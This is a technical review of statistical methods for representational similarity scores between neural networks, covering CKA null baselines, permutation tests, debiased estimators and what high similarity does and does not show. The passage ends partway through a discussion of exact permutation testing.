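# Null baselines, permutation tests and confidence intervals for claims that neural networks represent things similarly

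## Similarity scores and the questions a statistical test can ask of them

A representational similarity score measures, as a single number, how similar the internal activations of two neural networks are when both process the same inputs. Researchers use these scores to study how width and depth affect what a network learns, to compare training methods, and to compare artificial networks with brain recordings. In 2024, Huh and colleagues used them to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that representations converge as networks grow, even between image and text networks.

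A similarity score has no natural scale. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of 53 measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) point out that a value between a score's two extremes does not translate into an intuitive degree of similarity. For example, two vectors 18 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.95, which sounds like near identity. The score of two random representations can also change just because they have more dimensions. A claim based on a score therefore needs something to compare the score with, and the right comparison depends on the claim.

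### Four scores

A researcher shows both networks the same n stimuli (images, sentences or arithmetic problems) and records the activations at one layer of each. Each network's activations form a matrix, called its representation, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. We call the two matrices X and Y. Matching their columns one to one makes little sense, because the order of units is arbitrary and the layers may differ in width. *Representational geometry*, a review from neuroscience, describes the usual solution, which is to tabulate how each stimulus relates to every other stimulus inside each network and then compare the two tables. The tables can be compared because both are n by n, even when the layers differ in width.

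**Centered kernel alignment (CKA).** Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought this score to the comparison of networks. In its linear form, one subtracts each column's mean, computes the tables of inner products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and takes the cosine of the angle between the tables:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

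Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by one constant leaves CKA unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately did not make CKA invariant to every invertible linear map. A score with that invariance gives the same value for all full-rank representations with at least as many units as stimuli, so it is useless for wide layers.

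CKA also hardly responds to directions with little variance. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They had to remove 97% of the components before the CKA distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between models trained from two different seeds. By then, a simple classifier's accuracy on that layer had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%).

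**Representational similarity analysis (RSA).** This score starts from distances between stimuli, for example one minus the correlation of their activations. With D(X) and D(Y) as the lists of distances for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of stimuli, the common version is a rank correlation:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(rank D(X), rank D(Y))

Any distortion that keeps the distances in the same order leaves it unchanged.

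**Procrustes distance.** One rotates (and if necessary reflects) Y onto X as closely as possible and measures what remains:

d²(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Ding and colleagues first center both representations and scale them to norm 1, which puts d² between 0 and 2. The resulting distance doesn't depend on the representations' position, overall size or orientation.

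**Neighbour overlap.** For stimulus i, let A(i) and B(i) be the sets of its k nearest neighbours in the two networks. The score is the average share they have in common:

overlap(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

The score depends only on which points are the k nearest neighbours, not on how far away they are or how the other points are arranged.

These scores are not interchangeable, so any finding of "similarity" applies to the particular score used. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that RSA and linear CKA were among the most reliable measures for telling families of models apart, but that no single measure gave a complete account.

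### CKA by hand, with four stimuli

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a network small enough to work through by hand. The stimuli are the four compass directions, and the layer has four units whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. A unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative.

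In network A the preferred directions coincide with the stimuli, so each stimulus activates one unit at strength 1. In network B the preferred directions are rotated by 45 degrees, so each stimulus activates two adjacent units at about 0.71. Neighbouring stimuli in B share one active unit, so their inner product is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. Opposite stimuli share no active units, so their inner product is 0. Centering here amounts to subtracting the table's mean, which is 0.25 in A and 0.5 in B.

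| Pair of stimuli | Entries in the table | A, raw | A, centered | B, raw | B, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stimulus with itself | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neighbours | 8 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Opposites | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |

The entry-by-entry products add up to 4 × 0.375 + 8 × 0 + 4 × 0.125 = 2. The squared entries add up to 3 in A and 2 in B. So CKA = 2 / √6 ≈ 0.82.

The score is 0.82 because both networks keep the four stimuli apart, although most readers would take it for strong agreement. Network A treats all pairs of different stimuli alike, so swapping its north and east doesn't change its table, and all 24 ways of pairing A's stimuli with B's give 0.82. The score therefore doesn't show whether the networks place the same stimuli close together.

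Comparing B with an exact copy of itself gives a CKA of 1 for the true pairing and for the seven other pairings that keep opposites opposite. The remaining 16 pairings give 0.5, so the average over all 24 is 0.67.

### The statistical vocabulary

A test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement of no similarity or of no extra similarity. The null baseline is the score expected if that statement is true. In the toy case, if the null hypothesis is that the two arrangements of stimuli are unrelated, the baseline is far above zero, at 0.82 for A against B and 0.67 for B against its copy.

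The **p-value** is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A permutation test estimates it by shuffling which stimulus in one network is paired with which in the other, then calculating the fraction of pairings that score at least as high as the observed one. All 24 pairings of A with B do, so p = 1. When B is compared with its copy, 8 of 24 do, so p = 0.33. This is weak evidence despite the perfect score, because there are only four stimuli.

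Real studies have too many possible pairings to list, so they draw shuffles at random. With 5,000 shuffles plus the true pairing, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5001, or about 0.0002, according to the statistical guide in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026). A p-value is not the probability that two networks are unrelated. A tiny p-value also doesn't imply great similarity, because even a weak relation will produce one if there are enough stimuli.

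A permutation test requires **exchangeability**, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, shuffling does not change the distribution of the data. In an ordinary comparison of two groups, such as the one in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), the shuffle reassigns group labels. In a comparison of two networks, it changes which stimulus in one network is paired with which in the other. Suppose the stimuli are a thousand frames from ten films. Almost any network represents frames from the same film similarly, and shuffling single frames breaks up these groups, so the shuffled scores are too low and the true score looks exceptional by comparison. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) note in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that grouped stimuli require restricted shuffles that preserve the dependence. Here that could mean moving each film's frames together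 as a block.

An **effect size** measures how much similarity there is, rather than how surprising it would be under the null hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues propose a calibrated score that does this. Let s be the raw score and τ the threshold that at most 5% of shuffled scores exceed. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if that is negative. The 0.82 between A and B becomes 0, while perfect similarity stays at 1 as long as τ is below 1.

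A **confidence interval** is a range computed by a procedure that would capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. Researchers often compute it by bootstrap, resampling the data with replacement many times and measuring how much the result varies. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) examines pairs of networks with different training histories. In 16 of 20 pairs, further training under common conditions brought the accuracies together. The mean score for the internal difference that remained was 0.139, with a 95% interval from 0.127 to 0.153. Individual pairs ranged from 0.103 to 0.212. The interval describes uncertainty about the mean, so the score for a new pair could easily fall outside it.

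### What changes when someone repeats the study

Applying that definition requires choosing what changes when the experiment is repeated. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) compare models with brains and ask how much a result would vary with new subjects, new stimuli or both. A test that accounts only for variation between subjects does not justify a conclusion about other stimuli. When two artificial networks are compared, four things can differ between repetitions.

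- The **stimuli**. Another thousand images would give another score, and a narrow or easy set can make networks look more alike than they are.
- The **training seed**, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Retraining the same design gives a different network.
- The **layers compared**. Nobody draws these at random. A researcher usually picks them, often after looking at the scores, and a new pair of networks might lead to a different pick.
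- The **models chosen**. A claim about "vision models" rests on the handful that someone downloaded.

Shuffling the stimuli for one pair of trained networks answers none of the last three questions. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* makes the same distinction for brain data. Shuffling stimulus labels can establish that two distance tables are related, but the paper recommends a test across subjects for inference to a population, and requires at least 12 subjects. In machine learning, the equivalent of 12 subjects is 12 training runs, which helps explain why this kind of inference takes so much compute for large models.

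### Five claims and the comparison each one needs

Papers tend to slide between several claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| The two networks are related at all | The same score after shuffling the pairing of stimuli |
| Pair A is more similar than pair B | The difference between the two scores, with a confidence interval |
| Two networks are as similar as two seeds of one network | The seed baseline: scores between networks that differ only in seed |
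| Similarity grows with model size | A trend over independently trained models |
| Layer i corresponds to layer j | The best score anywhere in the layer grid, recomputed in each shuffle |

The weakest claim is that two networks are related at all, and shuffling is a good way to test it. Testing it matters because the null baseline of ordinary CKA rises with the width of the layers relative to n, so a score that looks high can be entirely due to chance. But rejecting "no relation" is a low bar, which almost any two competent vision models should clear when they process the same photographs.

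A small p-value for each of two pairs of networks does not show which pair is more similar. Schütt and colleagues therefore estimate both the variance of each score, for comparison with a fixed value such as zero, and the variance of the difference between scores, for comparison of one model with another. If both pairs were tested on the same stimuli, it makes sense to compute both scores on each resample of those stimuli and record the difference. If the claim is about two architectures rather than four particular networks, the random seeds have to vary as well. Unequal widths also make the raw scores harder to compare because they give the two scores different baselines.

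Variation between random seeds gives a natural baseline for how similar two networks can be expected to be. Ding and colleagues use it as a threshold, and call a difference detectable only when it exceeds the distance between two random initializations. A difference below the threshold may still matter, because the chosen score can miss it. In their BERT experiment, CKA detected a change only after the representation had been heavily damaged. A claim of equal similarity also needs a stated margin and a confidence interval that falls within it, since a non-significant difference may just reflect too few seeds.

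When the claim is that similarity grows with model size, the unit of evidence is the model rather than the pair. Gröger and colleagues re-examined convergence on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, drawn from five vision families and three language families. Each model appears in many pairs, and models in the same family share much of their design and training, so the 204 pairs provide far fewer than 204 independent observations. A p-value that treats the pairs as independent will be too small.

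Researchers usually identify corresponding layers by searching over many pairs. Two networks of 12 layers give a grid of 144 scores, and the largest of 144 chance scores is bound to look high next to a typical one. A max-statistic test accounts for this by applying the same shuffle to every layer, recomputing the whole grid, and keeping its maximum. If the observed maximum stands out from the shuffled maxima, some layer of one network is related to some layer of the other. To claim that layer 7 corresponds to layer 7, that pair must also beat its neighbours in the grid. Nearby layers can be hard to distinguish. When Ding and colleagues compared BERT models that differed only in seed, Procrustes distance distinguished layers only when they were at least four or five layers apart.

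### Why a shared algorithm does not follow

Passing every one of these comparisons would not show that two networks compute their answers in the same way, because the function a network computes and the geometry of its hidden layer can vary independently.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that linear networks with two layers of weights can produce the same outputs from different hidden representations. The output of such a network is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same, because the two changes cancel. But the hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x, and their inner products generally change too unless Q is a rotation or reflection. As a demonstration, they chose weights that solve a task about a hierarchy of items while the hidden activations of those items trace the shape of an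 elephant.

The opposite case, in which networks that compute different functions have similar representations, is more damaging to claims of similarity. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and nonlinear units such as ReLU. One can add hidden units to a network that copy the features of a second network with a quite different function, and set their output weights so that the additions cancel. The new units can then be duplicated and rescaled until they dominate the table of inner products. The first network's outputs stay the same, yet its similarity to the second can approach 1. For stimuli with many input dimensions, such as images, the correlation between the network's table and any reference table can come arbitrarily close to 1 or to −1. Adding n(n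 − 1)/2 − 1 hidden units is enough for this, where n is the number of stimuli, or 4,949 units for 100 stimuli. A permutation test on such a pair can correctly reject the null hypothesis, because the geometries are related, but this doesn't show that the networks compute similar functions.

The objection that training never produces such contrived networks has some merit. Both groups show that the freedom shrinks sharply for networks with the smallest possible weights. The idle features vanish and, under conditions that Theiss and colleagues spell out, the function a network computes determines its table of inner products. Braun and colleagues find that robustness to noise in the weights also forces the representation to reflect the task, whereas good generalization and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. A high score can therefore be evidence about computation if there are independent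 grounds for thinking that both networks are near such solutions, but shuffling stimuli cannot provide those grounds.

Very high similarity scores carry some functional information. In the experiments in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), the probability that two networks had closely matching accuracy approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1. But close functional agreement was also frequent at low representational similarity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound that links representational similarity to equivalence of mechanistic explanations, but it assumes that the representations are a fixed linear summary of the network's internal variables.

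Researchers can disagree about whether two networks use the same algorithm even when the networks compute the same function. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and concluded that minor changes in settings and initialization led to qualitatively different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that the two supposedly different designs implement one algorithm. The disagreement is partly about the level of description at which two procedures count as the same, and a CKA value for the two networks would not settle that.

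## Mathematical results on the scores of unrelated representations

Two representations with nothing in common usually get a positive CKA, because CKA adds up squared covariances, which can't cancel. If a unit in one network is unrelated to a unit in the other, the covariance of their activations over the n stimuli is zero on average. In any finite sample it comes out slightly above or below zero, and its square is positive either way. Apart from a constant factor, the numerator of CKA is the sum of these squares over all pairs of units, one from each network. For two layers of 1,000 units each, the sum has a million terms.

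### How chance covariances add up

Gröger and colleagues calculate this sum for a simple kind of noise. Every unit has mean 0 and variance 1, the units within a layer are uncorrelated, the stimuli are independent draws, and the two networks are independent of each other. The sample covariance between unit a of the first network and unit b of the second is

C_ab = (1/(n − 1)) Σ x_ia (y_ib − ȳ_b)

where the sum runs over the stimuli i. Hold the y values fixed for a moment. The x values are independent with variance 1, so the sum has mean 0 and variance Σ (y_ib − ȳ_b)², which is n − 1 on average. Dividing by (n − 1)² gives E[C_ab²] = 1/(n − 1). With d_x units in one layer and d_y in the other, the expected total is

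E‖C‖² = d_x d_y / (n − 1)

With 1,024 stimuli and 1,024 units per layer, the squared sample covariances between two unrelated layers add up to about 1,025, even though every true covariance is zero. A real relationship would give a sum about as large. The true covariance matrix of one such layer with itself has 1,024 ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its squared entries add up to 1,024.

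To turn the total into a CKA, one divides by the norms of the two layers' own covariance matrices. Chance inflates these too. Their squared entries add up to roughly d + d²/n, where d is the true part and d²/n the chance part. The result is

CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + n/d_x)(1 + n/d_y))

or d/(n + d) when both layers have width d. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give this as the limit for large n and large widths. With 1,024 stimuli, unrelated noise scores 0.11 at width 128, 0.50 at width 1,024 and 0.89 at width 8,192.

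Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) simulated this effect in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 stimuli by 1,024 units with other random matrices that had 10 to 250,000 units. Ordinary CKA rose with the width of the second matrix, and the formula predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71. The score levels off near 0.71 because the first matrix's width is fixed, and a score close to 1 requires both matrices to have many more units than stimuli.

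### The exact average over all shufflings

Unlike this noise, real layers have correlated units, and a few directions often carry most of the variance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average of CKA over every possible way of pairing one network's stimuli with the other's. The result requires no assumption about how the activations are distributed, and its proof is short.

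Let K and L be the two matrices of inner products after centering, and let tr(K) be the sum of K's diagonal. Shuffling the second network's stimuli reorders the rows and columns of L in the same way. This doesn't change ‖K‖ or ‖L‖, so averaging the score over shuffles only requires averaging the sum of products ⟨K, L⟩.

- A diagonal entry of L always lands on the diagonal. The average entry there is tr(L)/n.
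- Centering makes the whole table sum to zero, so the entries off the diagonal sum to −tr(L). There are n(n − 1) of them, so their average is −tr(L)/(n(n − 1)).

Multiplying these averages by the entries of K and adding up gives tr(K) tr(L)/(n − 1). Dividing by the norms gives

average CKA = √(ν_X ν_Y) / (n − 1), with ν = tr(K)² / ‖K‖² = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λ values are the variances along the principal components, and ν is the participation ratio, which measures a representation's effective dimension. If m directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, ν equals m. The null baseline of CKA is therefore the geometric mean of the two representations' effective dimensions, divided by n − 1.

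For the four-stimulus example in the previous section, the formula predicts the same averages as those found by listing all 24 pairings. Network A's centered table has a diagonal sum of 3 and squared entries that add up to 3, so ν = 9/3 = 3. Network B has ν = 4/2 = 2. The predicted average is √6/3 ≈ 0.82 for A against B and 2/3 ≈ 0.67 for B against its copy.

The proof also shows that the problem comes from the diagonal, which holds each stimulus's inner product with itself. These entries are never negative, and no shuffle can move them off the diagonal, so they are always matched with each other and contribute to the score.

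Statisticians had these results before anyone computed CKA on a neural network. Linear CKA is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, which Escoufier introduced in the early 1970s to compare two tables of measurements on the same objects. In their review *Tests of independence and Beyond*, Josse and Holmes (2013) credit the formula for the average RV to Kazi-Aoual and colleagues (1995) and cite Josse and colleagues (2008) for the variance and skewness. They conclude that an RV value is not informative on its own. They also note that separate fields have often rediscovered each other's measures of association.

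### Effective dimension rather than width

Width does not appear in the formula, so it matters only if it raises the effective dimension, as it does in isotropic noise (equal variance in every direction). The table applies the formula to two layers of the same kind with 1,024 stimuli.

| Both layers | Effective dimension | Average CKA when unrelated | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise, 128 units | 114 | 0.11 | 0.0012 |
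| Isotropic noise, 1,024 units | 512 | 0.50 | 0.0007 |
| Isotropic noise, 8,192 units | 909 | 0.89 | 0.0002 |
| Any width, effective dimension 20 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.0014 |

Two layers of 8,192 units can thus have a baseline of 0.89 or of 0.02. The effective dimension here is that of the recorded activations, so it can't exceed n − 1 and it depends on preprocessing. If one direction carries half of a layer's variance and thousands of others share the rest, the effective dimension is only about 4. Removing or clipping that direction would make the effective dimension many times larger and raise the baseline.

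The standard deviations come from a formula by Bavaud (2022), in *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration*. Bavaud averages over all rotations of one arrangement of stimuli relative to the other, instead of over shufflings. The mean is the same, and the variance takes a simple form:

Var = 2(n − 1 − ν_X)(n − 1 − ν_Y) / ((n − 2)(n − 1)²(n + 1))

Scores between unrelated layers vary very little from one set of images to another. If two such layers score 0.50 on 1,024 images, another 1,024 would give the same score to within about 0.001. A researcher who checks only that the result replicates will therefore be reassured by a score that reflects no relationship between the layers.

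The spread can't be converted directly into a p-value because the null distribution can be skewed. Bavaud shows that its skewness is proportional to the product of the skewnesses of the two lists of variances λ. In the extreme case, each representation varies along a single direction and CKA reduces to a squared correlation coefficient. Most chance values are then close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones.

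In practice, wider networks tend to have higher baselines. Gröger and colleagues compared last-layer features from two families of vision transformers, DINOv2 and AugReg, using 1,024 images throughout. The score that only 5% of shuffles exceed rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88). Width is a rough guide, but there is little reason to rely on it when the effective dimension is easy to compute. The formula needs only each network's own activations, so one can calculate the baseline before comparing the networks. Shi and colleagues did this for three families of language models, and their predictions closely tracked the thresholds they later obtained by shuffling.

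### Neighbour overlap, RSA and CCA

**Neighbour overlap** has a baseline that depends on neither width nor effective dimension. After a random shuffle, the k nearest neighbours of a stimulus in the second network are a random set of k out of the n − 1 other stimuli. Each of its k neighbours in the first network has a chance of k/(n − 1) of being in that set, so the expected overlap is

average overlap = k / (n − 1)

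With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the baseline is 0.0098. The number of shared neighbours for a single stimulus follows a hypergeometric distribution with a standard deviation of 0.31. If the stimuli contributed independently, the standard deviation of the overall score would be about 0.001, but Gröger and colleagues note that the null hypothesis does not imply this independence. Researchers can use the same k and n for every pair of networks, which makes comparisons between models of different sizes much safer. Comparisons between studies still need care, because raising k from 10 to 100 lifts the baseline to 0.098, as does cutting n to 103 with k at 10.

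**RSA** has a baseline of zero because it leaves out the diagonal, where the distance from a stimulus to itself carries no information, and because a correlation subtracts the mean of each list. Averaged over all shufflings, every entry in the second list of ranks is the same, so the average correlation is zero. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues with up to 2,048 units, RSA stayed near zero at every width.

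Procrustes distance can also make unrelated representations look similar, because it depends on the same inner products as CKA. When both representations are isotropic noise with many more dimensions than there are stimuli, all stimuli are nearly equidistant in each network. One arrangement can then be rotated almost perfectly onto the other, so the distance between the representations shrinks towards zero.

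**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** is an older family of scores. It finds the pair of directions, one in each representation, whose activations correlate most strongly across stimuli, then the next such pair, and so on, and averages the correlations. Because it first rescales every direction to equal variance, the argument about chance covariances doesn't apply. It matters instead whether the layers have as many units as there are stimuli, because CCA scores don't change under any invertible linear map and so have the weakness for wide layers mentioned earlier. With n − 1 independent units, weighted sums of a layer's activations can reproduce any centered pattern across the n stimuli, so the correlations are perfect whatever the data.

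Gröger and colleagues find that the mean CCA correlation between unrelated representations peaks when the width d is close to n, then falls roughly as n/d. This fall is expected if the mean is taken over all d directions, because at most n − 1 of them can have a nonzero correlation. PWCCA, a variant that weights each correlation by how much its direction contributes to the representation, approaches its maximum at around d = n and stays there. SVCCA, which first reduces each layer to a fixed number of high-variance directions, is largely insensitive to width. So a mean CCA score can rise or fall as networks get wider for reasons that have nothing to do with learning.

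### Inflation when the networks do share something

The baseline matters even when two networks share a real signal, as a construction by Gröger and colleagues shows. For each stimulus, they draw three independent vectors u, v and w of isotropic noise with d entries. The first network's activations are √ρ u + √(1 − ρ) v and the second's are √ρ u + √(1 − ρ) w, so ρ is the fraction of each network's variance that comes from the shared vector u. With unlimited stimuli, the CKA is exactly ρ². With a fixed number of stimuli, the measured CKA tends to 1 as the width d grows, for any ρ between 0 and 1.

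Unrelated random representations can have a high CKA score because random vectors in a very high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular and almost equally long. As the dimension d grows, each network's table of inner products between stimuli, divided by d, approaches the identity matrix. All pairs of different stimuli then have nearly the same similarity in both networks, which raises the CKA score.

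How fast this happens follows from the earlier calculation. The cross-covariance now has a true part of ρ²d as well as the chance part of d²/n. Writing b = d/(n + d) for the null baseline, one gets

measured CKA ≈ b + (1 − b) ρ²

| Width, with n = 1,024 | Unrelated (ρ = 0) | Half the variance shared (true CKA 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

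Two unrelated layers of 8,192 units score far higher than two layers of 128 units that share half of their variance. The difference between related and unrelated pairs also shrinks, from 0.22 at the smallest width to 0.03 at the largest, so subtracting the baseline b does not remove the dependence on width. One also has to divide the result by 1 − b, which recovers ρ² in this construction. The calibrated score from the previous section has the same form, with the permutation threshold in place of b. At this sample size, the threshold is only slightly above the average.

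### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, Smilde and colleagues proposed in 2009 to leave it out of the RV coefficient. Josse and Holmes describe a simulation with 20 observations and 100 variables in each table, in which the modified coefficient stayed around 0 for unrelated data. When Smilde and colleagues gradually increased the correlation between two tables, the ordinary coefficient moved only between 0.85 and 0.99.

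Deleting the diagonal after centering still leaves some of the bias. The remaining entries of each table sum to a negative number, so the product of the two tables' averages is positive. By the same reasoning as in the proof above, the remaining bias in the numerator is 1/n of the original, which is negligible for a thousand stimuli but not for ten.

Song and colleagues (2012) removed the bias completely. Their estimator starts from the uncentered tables with the diagonals set to zero, written K° and L°. It replaces the sum ⟨K, L⟩ with

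(1/(n(n − 3))) × [ Σ K°_ij L°_ij − (2/(n − 2)) Σ k_i l_i + k l / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) ]

Here k_i and l_i are the row sums of the two tables, and k and l are their grand totals. The first term compares the networks on pairs of different stimuli. The other two terms do the centering without multiplying any stimulus by itself. Debiased CKA uses this estimator in the numerator and for both self-comparisons in the denominator. It can be negative and needs at least four stimuli.

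Shi and colleagues show that when n stimuli are shuffled, debiased CKA has an average of exactly 0 and an average square of exactly 2/(n(n − 3)), whatever the representations' effective dimensions, provided that each representation's comparison with itself is positive. The standard deviation is about 0.0014 for 1,024 stimuli, 0.014 for 100 and 0.077 for 20. With 1,024 stimuli, a debiased CKA of 0.02 is about 14 standard deviations from zero but is still a very weak similarity.

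Debiasing can change what a study appears to find. Murphy and colleagues compared two vision networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with recordings of human brain activity for the same images. Ordinary CKA rose through the layers of both networks even when the researchers shuffled the images, so the rise alone is not evidence about visual processing. For magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, the true and shuffled orders gave equal scores. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. With the images in the right order, it was slightly positive for functional MRI and showed no similarity for MEG.

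Debiased CKA and the calibrated score remove much the same error. Gröger and colleagues found that the two agreed closely in a test with 1,024 stimuli and layers of equal width, both for pure noise and with a shared signal. They should diverge when one layer has a much higher effective dimension than the other, because debiased CKA corrects each layer's self-comparison separately, while the calibrated score divides by a single number.

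The estimator of Song and colleagues assumes that the stimuli are independent draws, which near-duplicates violate. In the earlier example of a thousand frames from ten films, two adjacent frames behave almost like one stimulus. Their inner product therefore acts much like a diagonal entry, but debiasing does not remove it. The relevant n in that example is closer to ten than to a thousand.

### When the recorded units are only a sample

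Debiased CKA takes the recorded units to be the whole representation. A brain recording captures a small fraction of the neurons in an area, and if the question concerns the whole area, debiased CKA is too low. The trouble lies in the denominator, which compares each representation with itself. Every unit meets itself there, which inflates the self-comparison. In the numerator the units come from different networks and never meet themselves. Chun and colleagues derive the approximate size of the error:

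average debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (γ_X − 1)/d_X)(1 + (γ_Y − 1)/d_Y))

Here γ is the effective dimension of the full population of units, measured with unlimited stimuli, and d is the number of units recorded. The formula assumes that all units have the same variance and that sampling noise in the estimates is small. If two populations represent the stimuli identically and each has an effective dimension of 300, their true CKA is 1, but the formula gives 0.40 for recordings of 200 units from each. Using more stimuli would not reduce this error.

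Their remedy follows the same logic as Song and colleagues' and drops the terms that pair a unit with itself, as well as those that pair a stimulus with itself. They tested it on two separate sets of electrodes in the same visual area of one monkey, where the true CKA should be 1. Ordinary and debiased CKA were far too low, while the new estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes. The new estimate assumes that the recorded units are independent draws from a much larger population. A small bias remains, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Averaging the numerator and denominator terms over N independent recordings before dividing shrinks this bias in proportion to 1/N.

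In their simulation, Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA was zero for random matrices of every width, and concluded that it no longer depends on the number of units. Chun and colleagues also dispute this conclusion, and the mathematics supports them. They point out that it holds only when the true similarity is zero. In the simulation, correcting for the limited number of stimuli makes the numerator of the formula above zero, so the score is zero whatever the denominator. For related representations, the number of recorded units still affects the score.

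It is less clear whether their correction suits artificial networks, because researchers can usually record every unit in a layer, leaving no larger population to estimate. When Gröger and colleagues applied a version of the correction to synthetic layers with a shared signal and independent noise in each unit, it gave values near the maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. On pure noise, it fluctuated widely around zero. They count this as a failure to correct for width, but the corrected score more likely estimates similarity in an infinite population of units. In such a population, independent noise averages out and only the shared signal remains, so a score near 1 is right. Without a signal, the denominator is near zero and the ratio becomes unstable.

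Debiased CKA is therefore the better choice for a claim about two particular layers with all their units. The correction for units matters when someone keeps only a random subset of them to save memory. If they keep 500 units from each of two much wider layers, each with an effective dimension of 100, debiased CKA would understate the similarity of the full layers by about 17%.

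## Permutation tests over stimuli and simulations with a known answer

Formulas for the null baseline exist for only a few scores, and most give an average but no p-value. A permutation test gives both for any score.

### The procedure

Take two representations X and Y of the same n stimuli.

1. Compute the observed score s from X and Y.
2. Leave X as it is, put the rows of Y in a random order, and recompute the score.
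3. Repeat step 2 K times, with a new random order each time.
4. Count how many of the K shuffled scores are at least as high as s. If the count is b, the p-value is (b + 1) / (K + 1).

For a distance, such as Procrustes, one counts the shuffled values that are at least as low.

Shuffling changes only which row of Y is paired with which row of X. Both layers keep their width, effective dimension and outliers, so these properties inflate the shuffled scores too.

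The test takes little compute for most scores. CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap use tables that only need to be computed once per network, and each shuffle just reorders a table. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles take 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for neighbour overlap, on an older consumer graphics card. Procrustes distance and CCA take longer because each shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition.

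### Why the p-value adds one

Many programs report b/K instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this usually produces too many false positives. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed score is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores, so b takes each value from 0 to K with probability 1/(K + 1). Suppose a researcher draws 20 shuffles and rejects when b/K is at most 0.05. That happens when b is 0 or 1, with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. With 200 shuffles the false-positive rate is 5.5%, which hardly matters for a single test.

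The added one matters a lot when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes will have b = 0 even if no gene has any effect. Without the added one, their p-values would be exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction for multiple testing. Someone who compares 204 unrelated pairs of networks with 200 shuffles each should likewise expect about one p-value of zero. With the added one, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or 0.005. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, would require 0.00025, and no pair can reach that with fewer than 4,079 shuffles.

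The corrected p-value is valid for any number of stimuli and shuffles. Under exchangeability, the true pairing is one of K + 1 equally plausible pairings. The p-value is at most 0.05 only if the observed score ranks in the top 5% of the K + 1 scores, which has a probability of at most 5%. This holds however the activations are distributed, and ties only make the test more conservative.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) fills a gap in this argument. The shuffled data sets are not independent draws from a null distribution, because they all rearrange the same activations. We can treat the true pairing as a random member of the set only if the allowed shuffles form a **group**. This means that leaving everything in place counts as an allowed shuffle, every allowed shuffle can be reversed by another allowed shuffle, and performing two in a row gives another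 allowed shuffle.

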